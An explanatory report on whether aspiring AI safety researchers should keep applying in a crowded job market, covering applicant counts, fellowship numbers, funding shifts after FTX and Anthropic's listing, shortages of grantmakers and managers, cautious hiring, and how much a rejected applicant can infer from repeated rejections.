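# Should aspiring AI safety researchers persist in an oversubscribed job market?

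## How crowded is the AI safety job market, and is it still short of talent?

AI safety is research, policy and support work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The jobs are mainly at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at nonprofits, governments and universities. Some workers run experiments on language models or protect AI companies' systems from theft. Others draft regulation, award grants or keep an organisation's accounts.

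Much of the AI safety field's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in EA, runs a job board and gives career advice, now mainly about AI. Many organisations offer fellowships, which are paid, fixed-term research or training placements that often come before a first job. One of these is MATS, a selective programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Most of the evidence about the job market comes from posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where applicants and employers discuss it.

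For several years, career advisers have said that the field needs more people, while applicants have reported hundreds of rivals for each opening. The figures give some support to both claims. Many junior applicants are competing for jobs, while organisations still struggle to find certain kinds of experienced people.

### "Talent gaps" and their critics

80,000 Hours began promoting the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015. Large funders had recently moved into causes such as AI, and their money created jobs faster than people with the right skills appeared. The funding came chiefly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which changed its name in late 2025 and is the field's largest philanthropic funder. The term caused confusion, and in 2018 the organisation that had promoted it took part of the blame in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a list of nine misconceptions.

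The list defines an organisation as talent-constrained when someone who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give (taking well-paid work elsewhere in order to donate). A funding-constrained organisation lacks money for good people or projects. The definition of talent-constrained doesn't depend on the number of applicants, so an employer can turn away 299 people out of 300 and still meet it, as long as the person it hires contributes more to it than her donations would have.

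80,000 Hours also concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute, because gaps persist when few people have the required skills. In 2018 AI work lacked machine learning researchers who could define new lines of research, people who could run small nonprofits, and policy experts who understood the subject, rather than people with general ability. The organisation added that a typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would reject most of them.

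*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post from early 2019, describes 20 applications in 12 months and no offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for a single research programme at Oxford. The applicant conceded that nobody in EA literally said so, but the message seemed to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The applications were for EA jobs in general, with only a few in AI. One commenter had better results, spending about 100 hours on applications in 2018 and getting three offers, including a place on the same Oxford programme.

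In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reported more than 100 applicants per post in AI safety and argued that the field needed more organisations.

Two years later Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, described about 25 applications since January, again across several EA causes. Most openings had drawn 300 to 400 candidates, and one at Open Philanthropy had drawn more than 1,200. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that five hiring rounds she had run there had drawn 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants. She also doubted that all 715 jobs then on the organisation's board could have hundreds of applicants from EA, a movement of perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people. Ball answered that applicants need not come from EA. Another commenter guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were automated or nearly effortless.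 Employers have the data that would settle this, but 80,000 Hours did not have it.

### What 300 applicants per job means

Application counts have kept rising. In 2026, one AI safety organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects position. But applications per job is a poor measure of competition, because one person applies to many jobs.

In a hypothetical market, 1,000 job seekers each apply to 30 of 100 jobs. If their 30,000 applications are spread evenly, each job receives 300, even though there are only ten job seekers per job. If employers chose by lottery, a single application would have a one in 300 chance of success, but a person who sent 30 would have about a one in ten chance of getting a job.

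Now let everyone apply to 39 jobs instead of 30. Each employer gets 390 applications, and nobody's prospects have changed.

Something like this has happened in the wider economy. In October 2026, LinkedIn reported that applications per applicant were 30% above their pre-pandemic level and global hiring was 30% below. With the same number of job seekers, those two changes alone would nearly double the applications per hire. Thirty applications is not many by current standards either. Burleigh (2026) reports in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* that users of one employment platform sent an average of 45 a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024, and that nearly two-thirds of job hunters use AI for tasks such as writing CVs and cover letters.

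The same calculation works very roughly for Ball's figures. If the 300 to 400 other applicants for each post applied to about 25 jobs each, as Ball did, there were 12 to 16 people per job. If they applied to only five each, there were 60 to 80. The estimate depends on how many AI safety jobs a typical seeker applies for, and that figure is missing.

Even ten people per job makes a hard market. Nine of the ten don't get a job, and many of them are still looking when the next year's newcomers arrive. Candidates also differ in strength, so treating hiring as a lottery underestimates the chances of stronger candidates and overestimates those of weaker ones. One hiring manager in 2026 routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go straight to the next stage. For a serious applicant, 20 is probably a better measure of the competition than 670.

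### Fellows, listings and headcount

Fellowships, the step before a job, are also oversubscribed. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reported that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, citing research she had not yet published. People also apply to several fellowships at once, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than 3%. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete technical programmes in 2026, and guessed that hundreds more would complete programmes in policy and governance.

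The supply of jobs has grown, though probably not at that pace. The longest series, in 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, averages 63 AI-related listings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, with a record in January 2025. Some of the rise may be because the organisation's job board got better at finding vacancies. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses later data from the same board and counts 3,654 AI safety and security listings from 540 organisations between March 2023 and March 2026, or about 100 a month. If the two counts used the same categories, listings averaged roughly 120 a month from January 2025 to March 2026, which is much slower growth than the 67% jump between 2023 and 2024.

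AI companies placed 645 of those listings, nonprofits 440, public bodies 386 and universities 229. The rest came from organisations that Zurek did not classify, many of them small companies. A few employers account for a large share of the listings, including Anthropic with 253 and the UK AI Security Institute with 215. Many jobs never reach the board because organisations fill them privately, and Zurek expected senior posts in particular to be missing.

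*Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (October 2026), a report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, says that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, put the rise in AI safety postings at 91% in twelve months. The report uses the term very broadly, to cover everyone from technical researchers to policy and compliance staff. Its examples include an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules on child protection and a Google strategist for child and family safety. Few people on the EA Forum would call those AI safety jobs. The report also gives no starting number, so the 91% can't be converted into a count of vacancies. The figure is therefore weak evidence that jobs in this field have nearly doubled. It better supports the claim that people with the relevant skills have more employers to try than the 80,000 Hours board would suggest.

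One researcher estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. He listed the organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each. A critic objected that this leaves out people who do safety research in university groups or companies without calling it that, and the true figure is probably higher. As of spring 2026, Zurek had found no reliable estimate for that year.

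These figures are discouraging when compared with the number of fellowships. Technical staff grew from about 300 to 600 in three years, a net gain of 100 a year, while at least 2,000 technical fellows were due to finish in 2026. Departures open up more jobs, some people complete two fellowships, and some fellows are students who aren't yet looking for work, but the gap is still wide. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If every fellowship did as well, at least 1,600 people would enter the field in one year, more than the whole headcount of 2025. Either that headcount misses a great many people or the other programmes place far fewer of their fellows than MATS does, and probably both are true. Zurek herself warned against applying the 80% to short or remote programmes.

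### Which people are scarce

The fellowships produce junior researchers, but employers report shortages of other kinds of staff. According to Zurek, technical work lacks senior researchers who need little supervision and can mentor others, and especially research managers. Information security is another gap. AI companies asked for it in nearly half of their listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, more often than they asked for research skills. Policy organisations want policy staff who also understand the technology, as well as experienced political operators. Heads of operations are hard to find, as are grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. Zurek found no solid evidence on whether founders are in short supply.

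She acknowledged that her evidence is narrow, since much of it comes from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Some of it is also anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. She had heard that hundreds of people apply for generalist openings and almost none meet the employer's expectations, but the manager she cited found 20 good candidates every time.

The job listings are consistent with the general picture but don't prove it. 80,000 Hours found that most AI roles on its board asked for one to nine years of experience, with fewer roles for entry-level or senior people. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those jobs.

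How often employers have to readvertise jobs would be a firmer test of a talent shortage than what they say they want. A reply under Ball's post on behalf of Animal Advocacy Careers, which recruits for another EA cause, gave such figures. Of the roughly 3,000 jobs it had published between 2021 and 2024, about 380 were high-impact roles in areas where skills were short. Employers had to readvertise 18% of those, compared with 2.5% of the others. So in that cause, at least, some jobs went unfilled while good candidates went without work. The same data for AI safety would be useful.

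### The dispute over "we need more people"

On 13 February 2026, Nick (2026) challenged 80,000 Hours in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking how a problem could be neglected when every job on the board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with elite credentials. Nick also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if they had money and the next few years were vital. If the real plan was a handful of paid roles, with everyone else donating or volunteering, Nick wanted the advisers to say so plainly.

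Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that applicants often have great credentials but still don't fit roles that require a particular skillset and a good deal of background in EA or AI safety. He also said that a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it lack the management capacity to absorb them. He added that competition is fiercest at EA organisations and that many useful jobs are elsewhere.

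Nick objected that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick whoever can deliver soonest with the least supervision, so "poor fit" may just describe what employers can demand in a crowded market. During the pandemic, when technology companies were desperate for staff, they hired people who weren't quite ready and trained them. If management is in short supply, he asked, why not spend money on managers and training? Barnes's two explanations still hold, since a small nonprofit can't absorb a bad hire the way a technology giant can. They explain why there are few jobs, but they don't show that a reader who hears "we need more people" will judge her chances correctly.

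Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, illustrated that point with a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city but runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as promised, but people who crossed town for nothing will not come back. He suggested that the restaurant keep advertising but state the limit. In 2018, 80,000 Hours had similarly proposed that organisations publish their usual ratio of applicants to hires.

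Ula Zarosa, who has worked at EA charities, doubted that anyone could state the odds without putting off the rare people whom employers most want. Staff at 80,000 Hours had similarly told Ball that some strong candidates underrate themselves and would not apply. Acceptance rates can also mislead. A reader replying to 80,000 Hours' list pointed out that Walmart's acceptance rate in Washington was about 2.6%, as low as that of many fellowships, though this is little guide to how good one must be to work there. An advert that gave the number of candidates who reached the final stage last time, and their previous experience, would put off fewer of the right people while giving others more useful information.

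## Why do organisations not hire more of the people who apply?

Nick had asked 80,000 Hours why organisations with money and urgent work didn't create more jobs. In 2023, one reason was that many of them had no money. By late 2026, money is much easier to find, at least for research, and hiring is limited more by the number of experienced people who can supervise new staff or decide which projects to fund. Slow, cautious hiring adds to the problem, though it probably affects who gets the jobs more than how many there are.

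### The shortage of money after FTX

The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly became a large new donor to AI safety in 2022. It gave the field's projects about $32 million between February and August, by one researcher's estimate, while Open Philanthropy gave a little over $70 million in the whole year. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned in an open letter that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Some groups that had already received money had to return it.

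Open Philanthropy responded by pausing most new grants in its longtermist programme, which covered humanity's long-run future, including AI safety. It kept its existing commitments but warned that it would have to be more selective after the pause. More projects were competing for its money, and a fall in Meta's share price had shrunk the fortune that funded it.

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller fund that makes many grants to individual researchers, meanwhile rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to the fund's grants report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The managers raised their bar for funding at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new bar. By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and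 the managers had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still passed.

Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Both sides wanted the fund to be more independent, so in 2023 Open Philanthropy switched to matching donations. For six months, it would add $2 to each $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Donors had used up the match by December, according to EA Funds (2023), the body that ran the LTFF. But the fund came to depend on small donors when donations had been falling for a year, as EA Funds had also reported.

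The managers set a target of at least $10 million for the coming year and appealed for donations in August. On 13 September, fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch 2023) reported that they had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching funds. That relieved the worst of the shortage for about six months, though he thought the fund could still make good use of more.

John Wentworth, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), saw the same change from outside the fund. For years, grantmakers had mostly told him that they lacked promising people and projects. Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that the situation had reversed within a month or two, and that by July 2023 money had become the main limit. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly word of mouth.

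He was probably right about the money, but grantmakers were scarce as well. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) that Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. She therefore advised against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

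The funding shortage mainly hurt people outside the large organisations. The LTFF's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, and typically paid one person to study or do research for some months. The squeeze in 2023 came partly from MATS participants who wanted to continue their projects after the programme, and whose applications were better than usual. A programme graduate whom the LTFF turned down that year may well have met its standard of a year earlier. Small new groups were also short of money. AI companies were much less exposed because they pay their safety staff from revenue and investment, so a rejection from Anthropic had little to do with FTX.

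### More money, and few people to give it away

Budgets have grown a great deal since then. The technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, the organisation expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main donor alone.

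Much more money may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds one or three shares for each one they pledge. But Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledges are not legally binding, and that the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients.

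Most of these donations have not begun. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell or give away some of theirs. The company has started to give, but its first gifts after a $50 million pledge to Bay Area nonprofits went to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. Canelakes also reports that Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, with no timetable for payouts.

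An applicant should therefore not count on jobs that this money might create. In 2022, some people left well-paid work to start AI safety organisations when FTX money seemed plentiful, and had to compete for much less funding a few months later. One forum commenter guessed that hundreds of people made career decisions they came to regret. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, so a repeat of FTX's fraud is unlikely, but its share price can fall and its founders can change their minds.

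The field also has only 30 to 60 grantmakers to decide who gets the money. In its May post, Coefficient Giving expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It often closed hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and had extended the deadline for the current round because too few people had applied.

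At those rates, a few extra grantmakers could handle a lot of money. If Anthropic's founders gave away their $112 billion over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, enough to occupy 6 to 19 more grantmakers. That is far fewer than the number of people looking for work, so it is odd that the posts are so hard to fill.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for another funder, found it odd too. He had heard from a member of Coefficient Giving's staff that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. He thought the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of clever people would apply and learn that the appeal wasn't meant for them. He also named five established organisations, including Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. If grants like those were available, it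 is unclear why money was waiting in an account.

Coefficient Giving replied that generalist posts often suited recent graduates, and that several had moved large sums within 18 months. (Another commenter noted that the graduates it named had all been to Harvard or Oxford.) But it said it could take on only so many beginners before it needed more managers. As for the five organisations, some groups want a wider range of donors, some could spend more but not well enough to beat the alternatives, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to have time to look at them. Only the last group is held back by a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving added that the work takes so long because staff increasingly identify a gap, design a project to fill it and search for a founder, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

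The head of the LTFF doubts that a lack of time to evaluate applications is the main obstacle. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), which announced the fund's closure, he put more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate. He thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that judgement. Most of the remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, where donors choose which evaluators to trust. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. If such schemes work, the field can make more grants without finding many more full-time grantmakers.

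Money is easier to find for research than for advocacy, meaning lobbying and public campaigns. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, a private foundation, which can't finance election campaigns and can give lobbying groups very little support. The Anthropic donations may not close the gap. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) expected them to favour groups that test AI models or do alignment research, and thought PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, an unlikely recipient. The shortage is uneven, though, as Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards. Someone who wants to campaign against the AI companies is more likely to face a funding shortage like that of 2023 than someone who wants to test their models.

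### Too few people to supervise

Money for salaries doesn't help an organisation much if its senior staff have no time for new colleagues. Barnes made this point for 80,000 Hours, and the most detailed evidence for it comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS.

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts for 30 minutes to two hours each. They promised anonymity and published a summary that covered only technical work. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors create new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

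Demand varied with the type of employer:

| Where the work is done | Most wanted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safety teams | Experienced Iterators, then Amplifiers | They had a long backlog of experiments |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators with some experience, then machine learning engineers | The founder usually supplied the ideas and did the managing |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | Growing teams needed people and project managers |
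| Universities | Iterators, then Connectors | They valued work that tied current AI to older research |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors | Funders preferred work on established research directions |

Few employers wanted Connectors, but many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be one. An applicant offering mainly a new theory of alignment was therefore competing for very few posts. But, as a commenter pointed out, asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking companies how many chief executives they want, because each already has one and the answers leave out people who might start the next organisation.

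A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, disputed the ranking for AI companies, saying that management was the most important role the team was hiring for and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth. One of the MATS interviewers replied that the two claims were compatible, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Employers can therefore want many more Iterators but be unable to hire them until they find a manager.

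At that ratio, organisations would need roughly 100 to 200 more managers to employ half of the 2,000 or more technical fellows expected to finish in 2026. By the estimate given earlier, about 600 people did technical AI safety work in 2025, so between a sixth and a third of them would have to become managers.

For the second study, from the last quarter of 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, this time including some in policy and governance. One person conducted them all and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a measurement. Employers still wanted Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance, but the main complaint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Even with funding, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so employers look for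 people who need almost no supervision.

This also affects how they choose. Employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. Either counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. References from professors counted for little. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". An employer with no time to correct a mistake wants to hear from someone who has seen the candidate work and knows what good work in the field looks like. A strong applicant from outside may not know anyone like that.

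Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. AI companies often gave the jobs of turning safety research into working products to their own engineers, who already knew the systems.

MATS chose whom to interview in both studies. It also trains researchers, places them with employers like these and raises money to do so, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs and that a mentor's recommendation matters more than a degree. The shortage of supervisors is a less convenient finding for MATS, because it implies that employers can't absorb all the people MATS and its rivals train. Coefficient Giving described the same limit on its own hiring, which gives that finding some independent support.

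Nick suggested spending money on managers. The 2024 interviews give this some support, since organisations had often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little background in AI safety, and the wider economy has plenty of good managers. An experienced manager from another industry can handle a team's schedule, recruitment and staff problems, which was mostly the help that growing groups wanted in 2024. But that manager may not be able to tell a junior researcher that her experiment is pointless. The shortage in late 2025 was of people who could make that judgement, which takes years of research to learn.

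### Slow and cautious hiring

Outside managers might help with part of the problem, but a set of interviews published in 2026 suggests that many don't feel welcome. The interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety or had recently done so, and to 7 leaders and recruiters on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as policy, law and technology.

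Seven of the 18 described hiring in the field as conservative. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. They would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. Another reached the last interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work. In some accounts, employers openly preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

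The complaint was about how candidates were judged as well as about length. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that tested how familiar a candidate was with the AI safety community, such as which events she had attended and whether she knew the vocabulary. A lawyer with 20 years' experience could fail these questions despite having everything the job required. Some organisations had also only recently begun to hire for operations or communications, so their interviewers were still learning how to judge candidates for those roles.

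Employers reply that a wrong hire can do real harm, particularly in a small team, and that a good CV is weak evidence. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter described applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their own CVs. Some of the extra stages are a sensible response to applications like these. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services was unconvinced. His industry accepted occasional bad hires and considered an empty post the bigger risk.

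Whether the caution is excessive depends on numbers that nobody seems to have published. Suppose that four more months of vetting would cut the chance of a bad hire from 30% to 15%. The employer would certainly lose four months of work to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile only if a bad hire would lose the employer more than about 27 months of a good hire's work. That could be true of a research lead who might take a whole team in the wrong direction, but it is hard to believe of an events coordinator.

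The interviews can't show how common such processes are. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, which probably attracted people with a grievance, and the interviewers didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. Faster hiring would add few jobs. If an organisation with one vacancy and 300 applicants chooses in two months instead of eight, it still rejects 299 people, though they find out sooner and the work starts earlier. Caution reduces the number of hires only when a round ends with a post unfilled, as has often happened at Coefficient Giving.

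The application process wastes a lot of applicants' time. In the interviewers' illustration, 500 people spend four hours each applying for one job, and 1,996 of those 2,000 hours go into unsuccessful applications. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with no effort from the applicants, the rest would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. Some organisations have proposed four-week work trials as a better use of everyone's time. MATS reports that these might let them assess four to five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does, and an outsider would finish with a colleague who has seen her work, which is what employers trust most.

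## Should a rejected applicant keep applying, or build skills elsewhere first?

A rejected applicant can apply again, work outside AI safety for a year or two and return with more experience, or do both at once. How she should divide her time depends on how much she can infer about her ability from the rejections, and on whether the jobs she is preparing for will still exist when she is ready.

### What 80,000 Hours tells applicants

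80,000 Hours' guide *AI safety technical research* warns that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get and that some people need several years to prepare, though exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

The guide includes some rough tests of fit from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. For theoretical research, a good sign is that the applicant could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science. Applicants can try the engineering tests at home before applying, but AI agents can now do much of the coding, so passing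 these tests proves less than it once did.

80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers to apply immediately for jobs running experiments, even if they have no background in machine learning. It suggests that others first work as software or machine learning engineers, or do a PhD if they hope to lead research, because the vast majority of research leads have one. A PhD takes four to six years and can be isolating. Even so, it advises against letting AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will transform society) decide whether to do one. It thinks a person's fit for a particular PhD matters more, and that students can do useful research along the way and drop out fairly easily if transformative AI arrives sooner.

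That passage, including its estimate that transformative AI is plausible by the end of the 2030s, has barely changed since 80,000 Hours published it in 2023. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, now sounds more urgent. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 7 May 2026, he said that many of the forecasters with the best records saw perhaps a 10% chance of AI automating AI research within the year.

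Todd thinks people can move into the field within months. He recommends that an applicant take a crash course in the subject, then talk to people at the organisations where she might work and ask what would put her in the best position to get a job there in three months. He then suggests she apply for as many jobs and fellowships as she can, and use any spare time for a project she can show employers.

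Many people who do all this will get no offers, as Todd acknowledged to 80,000 Hours. He advises them to spend the next one or two years learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or on a different cause, or to help from their current job. The three months are therefore the time a serious first attempt takes. Applicants who hear only about the three months may mistake a common result for a personal failure.

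The advice on AI companies has changed more. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many jobs advancing AI's capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could even help. The current version of its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which dates mostly from August 2024, is stricter. It still recommends some jobs in safety, security and governance, but it advises readers to avoid the vast majority of others, including operations and human resources, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. The technical research guide still describes leading AI companies as probably the best places to become a good machine learning engineer, though it warns of possible harm. A rejected applicant who follows both pages has to decide how much weight to give that warning.

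### Reasons to apply again

Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with how well people later do the job. Fellowships that receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Someone who suits one programme may also not suit a similar one, and Zurek gives the example of MATS and Astra, two AI safety fellowships. Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, so an applicant may be rejected even when places are left unfilled.

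Marius Hobbhahn puts less down to chance. He applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022, while doing a PhD in machine learning, and expected to find one easily. He didn't. He went on to lead Apollo Research, where he conducted some 70 to 100 interviews in a year, and concluded that hiring in the field mostly works. When he found out who had got the jobs he wanted, he could see why. (He is also an employer defending employers' judgement, and things turned out well for him.)

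Hobbhahn advises applicants to get better at the work itself and spend less time on interview puzzles or networking. He imagines two candidates with similar degrees applying for a job in interpretability. Both have interesting ideas, but one also has a finished three-month project with public code. The project is a small addition to years of education, but it lets the employer see how the candidate works and whether she finishes things. He thinks applicants can improve their chances a lot within a couple of months because the field is so young.

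Hobbhahn also wrote that a rejection without an interview means the applicant clearly isn't ready and should probably build skills for six months or so. A MATS mentor disagreed, having found CVs a very noisy guide. The mentor gives applicants a ten-hour task, and many of those accepted look mediocre on paper. Someone who never gets past the CV stage should therefore ask a person with hiring experience to read her application before studying for six months. If she keeps failing work tests, Hobbhahn's advice to build skills is better.

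MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety, but this is a less useful reason to persist. MATS chose these people from a large pool, partly for qualities that would have helped them find jobs anyway. The figure would be the same whether 10% or 60% of the people MATS rejected had also found work in the field. MATS's 2024 report found that the programme made a significant difference to the people it accepted, which doesn't show how rejected applicants fare. A survey of people who narrowly missed a place, taken a year or two later, would be a better guide for a rejected applicant. Some individual accounts exist, such as that of a person who was turned down by the course provider BlueDot and now helps to run its courses, but people who gave up are less likely to write about it.

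### How much to learn from a rejection

Suppose that an applicant thinks she is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 10% chance of an offer per application, or a weak one with a 1% chance. Strong candidates get rejected 90% of the time and weak ones 99%, so a single rejection tells her little. After *n* rejections, the probability that she is strong is

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

| Rejections so far | Chance that she is strong | Chance that the next application succeeds |
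|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |

Five rejections should hardly change an applicant's plans. After 20, her chance of getting at least one offer from another 20 applications is about 27%, down from 53% when she started. The pseudonymous applicant of 2019 spent seven to eight weeks of full-time work on 20 applications. A 27% chance of a job may be worth that much effort to someone who badly wants to work in AI safety, but it is a poor reason to leave a job where she is learning.

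How far an applicant got matters more than how many rejections she has. Suppose a strong candidate reaches the final round in 30% of her applications and a weak one in 5%, with the same chances of an offer as before. After five rejections, the chance that she is strong is 18% if she never reached a final round and 60% if she reached one. After 20 rejections, it is less than 1% if she reached none and 83% if she reached four.

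The calculation also assumes that employers decide independently, and often they don't. If five of them rejected her because her best project was hard to find in her CV, those rejections tell us no more about her ability than one would, and the chance that she is strong is still 48%. But a sixth application with the same CV will probably fail too.

Feedback can help the applicant decide what to do next. If an employer tells her that she came second, she has good reason to apply for similar jobs, while criticism of her experimental design gives her something to practise. The calculations treat her ability as fixed, so she should give her early rejections less weight if she has done a serious project since then.

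### If the next-best applicant gets the job

Most people who apply to AI safety organisations want to reduce the risks from AI as well as earn a living. For them, counterfactual impact matters most, meaning the difference between what happens if they take the job and what happens if someone else does.

If the best applicant for a junior post would do work worth 100 units a year and the runner-up 95, hiring the best one adds only five units a year. The total gain also depends on what the runner-up does instead. The field gains a whole extra worker if she takes another AI safety job that would have stayed empty, but only the five units if she leaves the field.

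Some people use this kind of reasoning to excuse taking harmful jobs at AI companies, arguing that someone else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is some evidence that the person will do the job better than the next in line. It adds that high pay and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

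The first point also applies to useful jobs, but only weakly when chance plays a large part in who gets hired. In that case, the person chosen over a rejected applicant was probably not much better than her, and hiring her instead wouldn't have added much. The point about pay and speed doesn't fit a nonprofit that takes eight months to choose among 20 good candidates. An applicant can therefore assume that the field loses little when she misses out on a popular junior post. She would add more in a job that employers struggle to fill, and those jobs usually require experience.

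### Building skills in industry or academia

Because supervisors are so scarce, experience makes an applicant more useful as well as easier to hire. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently, which applicants could show through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects.

Several of the 38 leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* said that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. They also recommended startups as places to learn operations and engineering.

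An ordinary job pays applicants while they build skills. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. A fellowship also pays, but it ends after a few months, and the fellow may have to start applying again. A PhD pays much less than industry, but it gives students practice in choosing research questions, which few junior jobs offer.

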